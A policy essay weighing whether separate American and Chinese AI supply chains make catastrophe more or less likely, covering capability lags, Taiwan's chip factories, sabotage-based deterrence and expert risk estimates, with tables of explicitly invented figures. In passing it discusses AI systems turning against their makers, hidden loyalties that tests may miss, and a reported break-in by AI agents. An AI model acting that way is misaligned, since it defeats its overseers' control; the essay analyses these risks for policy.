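Separate AI stacks can prevent a worldwide seizure of power only if the second-place bloc stays strong enough to resist. Chinese models trailed American ones by four to eight months, according to the middle and upper published estimates. How much this gap matters depends on how fast AI is improving.

One way to measure strength is how much expert work a bloc's AI can do in a day on a fixed number of chips. If that amount doubles every D months, a leader L months ahead can do 2^(L/D) times as much as the follower. The table uses three invented doubling rates.

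| Time for the amount of work to double | Leader's advantage with a 4-month lag | Leader's advantage with an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 256 times |

At the slowest rate of progress, the lag hardly affects the balance of power, but at the fastest, the same lag in months could give the leader an overwhelming advantage. If the leader's AI took over its research and made progress four times as fast, the doubling time would fall from four months to one. By the time a follower four months behind reached the point where this speedup began, the leader's advantage would have grown from 2 times to 16 times.

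The leader also needs time to use its advantage. Suppose a follower is four to eight months behind. If seizing power took the leader two years of building drones and factories, the follower would match the AI the leader started with at least 16 months before the leader finished. If it took three months, mostly of hacking, the leader would finish one to five months before the follower reached that level. The follower is therefore a much weaker check on a fast attack on computer systems than on a slow military build-up.

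The real gap could be larger than the estimates for two reasons. First, the estimates compare released models, and a group planning to seize power would keep its best model secret. If the leader's internal models were three months ahead of its public ones, a lag of four to eight months would become seven to eleven. With a four-month doubling time, the leader's advantage would be about 3.4 to 6.7 times. Second, a follower with a tenth as many chips can do only a tenth as much work with an equally good model. China is much further behind in chips than in models, so it may be less able to resist than the gap in models suggests.

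A country can check the leader in AI without equalling it. If it has nuclear weapons, it can deter an attack even if its AI is much worse, and it can threaten to sabotage the leader's data centres. Defenders may also need less ability than attackers, though this has not been true of every kind of hacking. Nobody knows how large an advantage in AI would be decisive. An advantage of 1.3 times almost certainly would not be, but one of 256 times might be if AI could quickly turn it into real power.

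To limit the leader's advantage among Western companies, Forethought suggests requiring the leading project to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing as its best one. Effective computing counts both the chips used and improvements in training methods. Buyers would be about a year behind if the leader's effective computing grew tenfold each year, and about a month behind if it grew tenfold in a month. Because the rule limits the gap in ability, the lag in time would shrink as progress sped up, which is when a fixed lag would become more dangerous.

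The United States is very unlikely to sell such models to China, and its chip controls may widen the gap between the two countries. A longer lead could allow more time for safety work, but it would also reduce foreign resistance to anyone who misused it. That reduction would be greatest during very fast progress, when a pause for safety would also be most valuable.

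## Mutual dependence, sabotage and the risk of war

A country that expects to fall too far behind in AI to resist the leader may consider using force while it still can. A war between the United States and China could kill millions of people even if no AI system failed. Such a war would most likely start over Taiwan, which makes chips that developers in both countries rely on.

### Why shared factories might keep the peace

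China claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. The island makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips and 99% of the Nvidia processors that train new AI models, the China scholar Eyck Freymann said in an interview carried by UALR Public Radio (2026). He thinks losing the factories could set the world economy back years. Believers in a "silicon shield" think China would lose too much by attacking, and other countries would have to defend Taiwan to protect their own supplies.

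Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that Taiwan's chip factories alone would do little to deter a Chinese invasion. If the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) could make chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China could capture its plants and run them. But TSMC's most advanced lines need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, as well as Japanese chemicals and American design software, so an invader could seize the plants and still be unable to make chips. Japan didn't face this problem when it seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies in 1942, because whoever held the fields could pump the oil.

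Their evidence comes from *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), which compared past international crises to see which ones escalated. It found that supply chains of this kind generally make conflict less likely. But no past crisis involved a place as central to a major industry as Taiwan is to AI, so the comparison is of little use for estimating how strong the effect would be there.

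Konrad Young, a former research director at TSMC, doubts that countries would send forces to Taiwan for its chips alone, according to the Taiwanese news site NOWnews. He thinks allies may have other reasons to help, such as the island's position off the Chinese coast. He also points out that a shield, as Taiwan's chip industry is often called, is usually the first thing an enemy hits. Beijing's aims have little to do with chips. Its forces shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1958, decades before TSMC existed.

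The 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran shows that states will fight over a route even when much of the world needs it. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz with mines and strikes on ships, and the United States then blockaded Iranian trade, according to Labh (2026), in *The maritime chokepoints that could be worse than Hormuz*. The world's need for the strait gave Iran a way to hurt countries far from the battlefield.

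### How dependence can lead to conflict

A state that controls something others need can threaten to withhold it. *Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how global networks tend to grow around a few central points, such as SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. A government can watch what passes through such a point or shut a rival out if it has legal power over the point and domestic institutions that let it use that power.

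The United States can block sales by Nvidia and the makers of chip-design software, but it needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation to control most chip-making machines. China can similarly restrict exports of rare earths, the metals in many motors and magnets. In 2025 each side restricted supplies to the other, and Washington lifted its limits on design software in July as part of a deal that also covered rare earths. Mutual dependence let each government put pressure on the other, but it also gave both a reason to settle.

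The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that the effect of trade on peace depends on what leaders expect. They have a reason to keep the peace if they think trade will continue, but if they expect to lose vital supplies, they have a reason to start a crisis before they grow weaker. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off the supply in the summer of 1941. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, partly to protect its advance on the oil fields of Southeast Asia.

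Monteiro and Debs (2018) object in *An Economic Theory of War* that Copeland does not explain where such expectations come from, which makes the theory hard to test. The objection is weaker for chips, because Washington publishes its export rules and Beijing can see them tighten and loosen.

### What changes as China makes its own chips

A simple calculation combines these claims. Let S be the value to China of the chips it gets through Taiwan, p the chance that it keeps getting them in peace, and k the share it could still get after a war by running captured factories. China can expect chips worth pS in peace and kS after a war, so by going to war it would lose (p − k) × S in chips, as well as lives, money and other trade. If (p − k) × S is negative, the need for chips is a reason to fight. The numbers in the table are invented.

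| Situation | S | p | k | Cost of war in chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China trusts the supply | 100 | 0.9 | 0 | 90 |
| Export controls make the supply doubtful | 100 | 0.4 | 0 | 40 |
| China also makes most of its own chips | 30 | 0.4 | 0 | 12 |
| China can also run captured factories | 30 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −6 |
| A country in Japan's position in 1941 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −50 |

Export controls weaken the shield even before China replaces any foreign chips with its own, because they reduce the supply it would lose by going to war. Chips made in China weaken it further, but they also remove the danger Copeland describes, since a country that can manage without foreign chips has little reason to fight for them. If China learned to make its own lithography machines and chemicals, it might be able to run captured chip plants that survived the fighting, but by then it would need them less.

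The calculation leaves out what a war would do to the rival. If Chinese developers no longer needed chips made in Taiwan and American ones still did, the destruction of TSMC's plants would hurt the United States far more than China. A Chinese official who believed that the AI race would decide which country dominated the other might count that as a gain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

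The United States is also trying to depend less on Taiwan, and its CHIPS and Science Act provides more than $50 billion for domestic chip factories and research. Pham and Scholten fear that a country able to manage without Taiwan's factories would be less willing to defend them. They would rather spread factories among allies, so that the United States has a reserve while still needing its allies. Young raises the more extreme possibility that, if China invaded, the United States would destroy the Taiwanese plants itself and rely on TSMC's factories in Arizona.

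China's own chips also reduce what Washington can gain by threatening to withhold American ones. Suppose China would face a 90% chance of a cut-off if it refused an American demand and a 20% chance if it agreed. Agreeing would reduce its expected loss by 70 if S were 100, but by only 21 if S were 30. The threat also works only if China believes that giving way will restore the supply. If it expected the controls to stay whatever it did, agreeing would reduce its expected loss by almost nothing. Pham and Scholten therefore recommend narrow controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them.

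They accept that controls delay China, since credible assessments put a working Chinese version of ASML's best machines no earlier than 2030. Their case against broad controls assumes that the danger of war is spread over many years, so someone who thinks a Chinese attack is most likely before 2030 could reasonably prefer the technological lead.

### Threatening to disable a rival's AI project

A government could also attack its rival's AI directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, propose using the threat of such attacks to prevent a race to superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental work.

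Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a country that alone had superintelligent AI could invent weapons its rivals could not match, and perhaps disable their nuclear forces. Rivals could not trust any promise of restraint, and they would also suffer if the developer lost control of the AI, so they would try to sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every government expected this, none would gain much by rushing ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would launch nuclear weapons because both would be destroyed.

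Sabotage could start with covert interference in a training run and escalate through open cyber attacks to missile strikes on data centres or attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The clearest suggested trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its own successors without people.

This plan threatens to stop the project in advance, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is less reassuring in 2026, now that those efforts and other disputes have ended in open conflict.

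### What each side must see and reach

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), this kind of deterrence is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can sabotage it. Satellites can find a rival's data centres, but learning whether the AI inside has taken over its own research requires spies, stolen files or inspectors.

Separate stacks make it harder for the United States to track Chinese AI projects, because it would lose the sales and rental records, and perhaps the open weights, that now reveal much about them. China would lose less from separation, since it has never had much control over American hardware. Poor information could lead either side to ignore a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

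Separation also affects how easily each side can sabotage the other. Equipment is easier to damage if saboteurs can buy and study it. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009, attacked industrial controllers made by the German company Siemens. American agents would know far less about Huawei's chips and software than about Nvidia's, and a domestic Chinese supply chain would give them fewer chances to tamper with parts in transit.

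Separate stacks are easier targets in other respects. If Chinese developers trained their models in Malaysia, an attack on the data centre would be an attack on Malaysia too. As long as both sides relied on TSMC, neither could block its output without hurting itself. With separate stacks, each side could attack facilities that only its rival relied on.

Once a project becomes hard to hack or infiltrate, rivals can threaten it mainly with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that deterrence based on missiles alone would be dangerously unstable. Closed, unfamiliar national systems would bring the two sides closer to relying on it.

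### Objections and replies

In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence and finds that it has no trigger that a rival could reliably detect. AI takes over research gradually, so a developer could go from automating 40% of its research to 50% and then 60% without crossing an obvious line. The last steps might also happen too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues say that threats of sabotage would force rivals to accept inspections, but Abecassis points out that a government would need the inspections first to know when to carry out the threat.

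He also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and could restart from the last good one. Stuxnet probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11% of the chips at the start of a 90-day training run, the run would finish about 11 days late. To delay the run by six months, an attacker would have to destroy two-thirds of the chips and prevent the developer from replacing them. In war games Abecassis has taken part in, the two sides often sabotaged each other and both continued more slowly.

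In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) find a different weakness. A government may decide that it has nothing to lose by continuing its project, because if it stops, it loses the project just as it would if a rival destroyed it. They also worry that bad intelligence could lead to an attack on a project that was nowhere near superintelligence.

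Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the second danger exists in any race to superintelligence, with or without their plan. They expect recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. In their view, vague triggers can still deter. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyber attack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. They argue that even a rival determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and might choose less dangerous methods.

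These replies make a better case that threats would slow a race than that they would prevent one. I am unconvinced by one of these replies, Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that the threat works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack. That may be true of its effect on the project, but a government that cannot identify the saboteur may retaliate against the wrong country or mistake an ordinary software fault for sabotage. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached on military AI in November 2026 does not appear to cover either case.

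Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, tries to quantify the disagreement. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are personal guesses, but they show that someone can think each step more likely than not and still expect deterrence to fail. Delaney adds that Chinese attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

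Some later proposals aim to make sabotage unnecessary. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry and society resilient enough to withstand a rival's attacks. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) adds mutual restraint and reassurance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests ways for a leading country to show that it will not use its AI to dominate others, such as training its models to respect other countries' sovereignty.

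Resilience conflicts with MAIM, whose supporters want data centres to stay vulnerable so that threats remain believable. Resilience also fits better with separate stacks, because a country with its own chip factories could survive a blockade of Taiwan. Neither resilience nor MAIM is settled policy yet. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that the United States lacks a clear commitment on how it would respond to theft or sabotage of its AI, which is a significant gap in its strategy.

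### When separation makes war more or less likely

Separation is most dangerous while it is incomplete. A country that still needs foreign chips but no longer expects to get them loses a reason to keep the peace before it can make its own. A sudden cut-off during a crisis would be worse than controls that tighten on a published schedule, because it would leave the country no time to adapt and would look like preparation for war.

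The risk of an attack also depends on how far a country lags in AI. Delaney notes that China would have little reason to attack American projects if its own AI stayed nearly as good. Chip controls that left it far behind, while American companies openly aimed for superintelligence, would give it more reason to attack. Countries with no leading developers could be even more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models.

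Separation could make war less likely if both blocs could meet their own needs, kept similar abilities and let inspectors see enough to rule out a secret breakthrough. Neither would then need Taiwan's factories or feel forced to strike first out of fear. But separation would also remove much of the protection the silicon shield was supposed to provide, so peace over Taiwan would depend more on armed forces and politics. Taiwan's government seems to be preparing for that, as it is betting on drone swarms as well as chips to deter Beijing (Campbell, 2026, *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield*).

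In late 2026 China still needed foreign chip-making machines and memory, had little reason to trust that the supply would continue, and produced far less computing power than the United States. That is close to the dangerous middle stage. I think further abrupt restrictions would raise the chance of war, though probably by less than a change in the military balance or in Taiwan's political status.

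## The assumptions that decide the balance

Further separation of the AI stacks would probably make some catastrophes more likely and others less likely, so an overall answer has to weigh them against each other. One way is to estimate the chance of a catastrophe by each of four routes, multiply each chance by a factor for the effect of separation, and add the results. The routes are loss of control (including accidents), misuse, war, and seizure of power. A factor of 1.2 means that separation makes a route 20% more likely, and a factor of 0.9 means 10% less likely.

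### Three people with different fears

Three people agree on what would happen if, starting from the partial separation of late 2026, Washington strictly enforced its chip rules and Beijing ended open-weight releases. They think loss of control would become more likely, because developers would rush and get fewer outside tests and warnings. They also expect war to become more likely, because China would lose less if fighting stopped Taiwan's chip factories. They think misuse would become a little less likely, because criminals could download fewer attack tools. They expect a worldwide seizure of power to become less likely too, because nobody could cut off a bloc that made its own chips.

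The three people differ only in which route they fear most. Each puts that route at 10% and the others at 2%. Every number in the table is invented.

| Route | Factor | Fears loss of control | Fears misuse | Fears seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 1.2 | 10% → 12% | 2% → 2.4% | 2% → 2.4% |
| Misuse | 0.9 | 2% → 1.8% | 10% → 9% | 2% → 1.8% |
| War | 1.3 | 2% → 2.6% | 2% → 2.6% | 2% → 2.6% |
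| Seizure of power | 0.7 | 2% → 1.4% | 2% → 1.4% | 10% → 7% |
| Total | | 16% → 17.8% | 16% → 15.4% | 16% → 13.8% |

Fragmentation raises the total catastrophic risk estimated by the person who fears loss of control and lowers the totals estimated by the other two, but changing a single assumption can reverse each result.

For the person who fears loss of control, the effects on the other three routes almost cancel out. Separation would therefore lower the total if the factor for loss of control were below 1.02 instead of 1.2. That could happen if chip controls gave American developers a longer lead and they used it to work on safety. The answer would also change if this person came to put the risk of losing control under 1%, perhaps because researchers had found a reliable way to make AI do what people intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even if every advanced system used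 such a method, it would remove only one of several independent catastrophic risks.

The person who fears misuse would change sides if the misuse factor were above 0.96. If American companies published the attack tools that Chinese companies held back, the factor might be 1, which would raise the total to 16.4%.

The person who fears seizure of power would conclude that fragmentation raises total risk if the factor for that route were above 0.92. The 0.7 estimate covers only a worldwide dictatorship. Someone who thinks a dictatorship over one bloc is just as bad might choose 1.1, because rivalry gives governments a reason to merge their AI companies and hide the work. That would raise the total to 17.8%.

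Adding the routes' probabilities slightly overstates the total risk, since more than one catastrophe could happen. If the routes were independent, the chance of at least one would start at 15.3%, not 16%. A more serious problem is that one route can lead to another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) calls these second-order effects and gives the example of AI causing mass unemployment, which then causes political collapse. A war could also make developers drop their precautions, so anything that made war more likely would also make loss of control more likely.

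### How experts weigh the dangers

The best recent evidence on how much weight each route deserves comes from a survey of 272 AI experts in 37 countries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers, over three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, first if companies and governments carried on as they were and then if they took cost-effective precautions.

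| Risk | No new precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

These percentages are probably too high to use as forecasts. They count any event that causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts on a danger often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. The experts also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and 79% of those who gave a region were from Europe or North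 America.

The order of the risks is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for power centralization runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, a range that includes the central estimates for all the other risks in the table. When all the experts named the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% chose weapons and cyber attacks, 23.5% chose power centralization and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities.

With these estimates, the model's result depends heavily on definitions. If loss of control has a weight of 17%, misuse 21% and seizure of power 18%, separation would reduce the total by 4.1 points, using the same invented factors. That total leaves out war, because none of the 24 risks is war between states as such. War would need a weight of about 14% to cancel the reduction.

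But the survey's category of power centralization also includes an unfair distribution of wealth. If only a third of the 18% concerned a seizure of power, the reduction would shrink to half a point, and a 2% risk of war would be enough to cancel it. Even this estimate is rough, because several of the categories overlap and Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance of more than one catastrophe.

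The estimated effect of precautions may be more informative than the ranking. Experts thought cost-effective measures would cut the risk from competitive dynamics by more than half, but the risk from power centralization by only about two-fifths. If they are right, governments could reduce the harm from racing more easily than from concentrated power, which favours several projects over one. But the survey did not define the measures, so experts may have had different policies in mind.

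More than 100 independent experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advice from a panel that included nominees of more than 30 countries. The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but does not rank them. The evidence is strongest for some kinds of misuse, since criminals and state-linked attackers already use AI for hacking. Evidence on future dangers comes mainly from theory, modelling and laboratory studies. The report has no section on war between states or on seizure of power, so it is a poor guide to half of the routes in the model.

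The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current systems lack the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, though they are improving in relevant areas. It relies on research published before December 2025, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following July. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out in August, still describes the evidence as being about particular abilities, not a full loss of control. How much weight to give loss of control therefore depends mostly on what people expect from later systems.

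### Direct comparisons of one project and several

Few writers have compared the effects of integration and separation one by one. Forethought comes closest in what it calls a rough research note, where it argues tentatively against merging the West's AI developers. It could not tell how a merger would affect the race with China or the risk of theft.

Pooling American chips in a single project could lengthen the lead over China and leave more time to pause. But China might pool its chips too, and a larger organisation could be slower. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it harder to justify stopping. Forethought expects a merger to protect models from criminals more than from the Chinese state, which would try harder to steal them.

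Forethought's main objection to a merger, that it would concentrate power, also counts in favour of rival blocs, because they are separate centres of power. Its view of racing applies less well to blocs, because Forethought expects regulation to control much of the racing between Western companies, and no government can regulate both American and Chinese developers.

*AI centralization and the One Ring* similarly argues that having several projects could remove much of the worry about a dominant project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a single project run jointly by many countries, which could slow down for safety research without the risk of a rival overtaking it. The paper warns that this would require coordination that is perhaps unprecedented, and that the project could become very powerful compared with any one member state.

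*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2026), the strongest recent plea for integration, blames export controls, supply-chain decoupling and rules made by "small cliques" for weakening cooperation, and argues that no country can deal with global dangers alone. This is a good reason to share warnings about harms that cross borders, but a weaker reason for everyone to use the same chips and models, because a fault in those could itself become a global danger.

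### Whether one failure is enough

Fragmentation looks worse if a single failure anywhere can cause a catastrophe, and better if many systems have to fail together. Suppose a share s of the risk of losing control comes from scenarios where one failure is enough, and the rest from scenarios where many systems must fail. If fragmentation raised the first part by 30% and halved the second (both invented figures), it would multiply the total risk by 1.3s + 0.5(1 − s). The total risk would then rise whenever s was above 62.5%.

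Both kinds of case have occurred on a smaller scale. One developer's open-weight release can help attackers everywhere, while the CrowdStrike outage spread because so many organisations used the same software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a local error becomes a far wider disaster only under several conditions, such as AI that works across many fields, uses outside tools and runs in many places. It also notes that it is much easier to show that AI could cause severe disruption than that it could cause extinction. No one has good evidence on how large s is for the worst outcomes.

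The answer may depend on whether a well-behaved AI could contain a dangerous one. Suppose two blocs each build a very powerful system, and each system has an independent 20% chance of turning against its makers. If a well-behaved system could stop a dangerous one, catastrophe would require both to turn, which has a 4% chance. If it could not, one would be enough, and the chance that at least one turns is 36%. The chance with a single world project would be 20%, so having two blocs would make catastrophe much less likely in the first case and much more likely in the second.

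The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in hacking, the area with the most evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that a system that starts with the right goals might not keep them if it had to compete with powerful systems that lacked them.

### How alike the models are

Similarity between models weakens the case for separation, but only for disasters that need several systems to fail. If American and Chinese models shared most of their faults, separation might reduce those disasters by 10% instead of 50%. In the formula above, separation would then raise the risk of losing control whenever s was above 25%, so it would be much harder to justify. In the example of two powerful systems, identical flaws would make both turn against their makers 20% of the time, so the second bloc would provide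 no protection.

Models from different developers often make the same mistakes on exam questions, which is a reason to expect only modest protection from separate stacks. Researchers have not measured whether American and Chinese models fail in the same dangerous situations, though this assumption is easier to test than most of the others.

### Whether rivals would have cooperated anyway

Separation can prevent only cooperation that would otherwise have happened. Suppose an agreement on inspections would halve a 10% risk of losing control of AI. If the chance of reaching one were 30% with shared chips and 20% with separate chips, separation would add 0.5 percentage points to the risk. If the chances were 3% and 2%, it would add only 0.05 points.

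The evidence is mixed, but separation alone has probably not prevented much cooperation so far. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles despite having separate industries, so cooperation does not require a shared supply chain. Washington and Beijing agreed to an incident channel after four years of chip controls, but they do not appear to have built it. OpenAI's slow warning to Australia suggests that even friendly governments would not share everything.

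*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that advanced AI might help governments monitor arms control agreements and make promises they could not easily break. If so, cooperation could matter more in future, and separate systems could become an obstacle to it because each side would have to trust the other's AI to do the monitoring.

### Whether governments control their developers

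A government that controls its AI developers can stop a dangerous release or enforce a treaty, but it can also keep the best AI for itself. Strong government control therefore makes fragmentation safer if the main concern is misuse, and more dangerous if the main concern is a seizure of power.

Suppose that, in the model, firm control in both blocs lowered the misuse factor from 0.9 to 0.7 and raised the factor for seizure of power from 0.7 to 0.9. The total risk after separation would then fall from 15.4% to 13.8% for someone who fears misuse, and rise from 13.8% to 15.4% for someone who fears a seizure of power.

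Beijing's draft export rules and Washington's order to Anthropic show that both governments can restrict access to models abroad. There is less evidence that either could make its companies slow down at home. Saeri and colleagues found that experts assigned the main responsibility for nearly all the risks to AI developers and governments. But Saeri and colleagues argue that competition could weaken both groups' efforts to manage those risks, since a careful company loses ground to its rivals and may then lobby for looser rules.

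### How large and stable the capability gap is

A small gap helps a rival resist a worldwide seizure of power, so the person who fears such a seizure should worry if chip controls left China too weak to resist. If the factor for seizure of power became 1, separation would raise this person's total risk from 16% to 16.8%. But a small gap may also make developers rush, and a moderate gap could be worst for safety if the countries are very hostile, because the one behind may gamble on catching up.

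Published estimates put the gap at two to eight months for models and much larger for chips. These figures are little help in predicting how long the gap would last. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that the race may not have a single winner if several developers reach advanced AI at about the same time, or if spying and independent discovery spread it. Closed models and stricter security would slow that spread, so fragmentation could make a lead last longer.

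The two sides also have to know how large the gap is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often imprecise. Both governments could therefore believe they were ahead and go into a war expecting to win. A secret cyber attack could make this worse if one side did not know its defences had already failed. Better information about the gap would reduce this danger, though it might intensify a close race.

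### How fast AI advances

Every other assumption matters more if AI progress is fast. A lag of a few months could become decisive, and inspectors or incident reports might arrive too late to help. If progress is slow, governments would have time to build communication channels and reach agreements between blocs with separate AI stacks, and a bloc eight months behind could still defend itself.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it plausible that progress between now and 2030 could slow, continue at recent rates or accelerate dramatically. A dramatic acceleration could happen if AI speeds up AI research. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites, more than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that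 new ideas still have to go through procurement, manufacturing and adoption in everyday use.

Very fast progress makes separate stacks riskier relative to a stable agreement, because it leaves less time to correct mistakes and could tempt a government to attack a rival to avoid falling behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that nuclear powers are unlikely to fight over work that looks harmless, or over a superintelligence their leaders dismiss as science fiction, but might do so if they could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

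Fast progress can, however, make a second bloc preferable to a single dominant project. Forethought argues that whether the first project to build AGI could decide the world's future depends on how fast, large and concentrated the advance is. A rival only weeks behind might prevent that, but one a year behind probably could not.

### Which layers are separate

In the model, separation is a single change, but governments can separate their chip supplies while still sharing safety information, or keep their AI models secret while still buying the same chips. The table compares four combinations. Safety information means test methods, test results and incident warnings, which blocs can exchange without sharing model weights.

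| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared chips, shared safety information | Warnings spread, but so can hardware faults | Both sides can prepare defences | Both lose if Taiwan's factories stop | Supplier can cut off a rival |
| Shared chips, secret models | A close race with few outside checks | Fewer public attack tools, but less warning | Both still need Taiwan, but neither can rule out a secret breakthrough | Abuses are hard to expose |
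| Separate chips, shared safety information | Warnings spread and hardware faults do not | Both sides can prepare defences | Less to lose over Taiwan, but fewer surprises | Rival is harder to cut off |
| Separate chips, secret models | Each side may repeat the other's mistakes | Fewer public attack tools, but less warning | Less to lose and more surprises | Rival is harder to cut off, but abuses are hard to expose |

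Sharing safety information helps on most routes to catastrophe, whether or not the chips are separate. Separating the chips has mixed effects with or without that sharing. Sharing matters most to the person who fears loss of control. If good tests and warnings lowered the factor for that route from 1.2 to 1, the total risk after separation would be 15.8%, slightly below the starting 16%, so separate chips would become acceptable to someone who had opposed them.

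Separating chips while sharing safety information resembles the Cold War arrangement in which the United States and the Soviet Union had separate missile industries but shared a hotline. It also builds on existing rules. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* finds that safety rules in the United States, China, the European Union and the United Arab Emirates increasingly require tests for the same few dangers. Some of those tests would have to stay secret, but scientists could standardise others for use in any country.

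Sharing information has limits. Someone who seized control of a bloc's AI could stop sending honest reports, and test results probably wouldn't reveal a hidden loyalty in a model that outsiders couldn't examine. Chip restrictions can also damage the relations that make sharing possible, as Beijing's threat of countermeasures in November shows.

In late 2026 the United States and China were somewhere between the four combinations of shared or separate chips and open or secret models. They shared some chips, and open Chinese weights gave foreign testers information that no agreement required China to disclose. The American data-centre rule and the Chinese draft on model exports would both push them towards separate chips and secret models, the combination that gives each bloc the fewest ways to notice a danger in the other.
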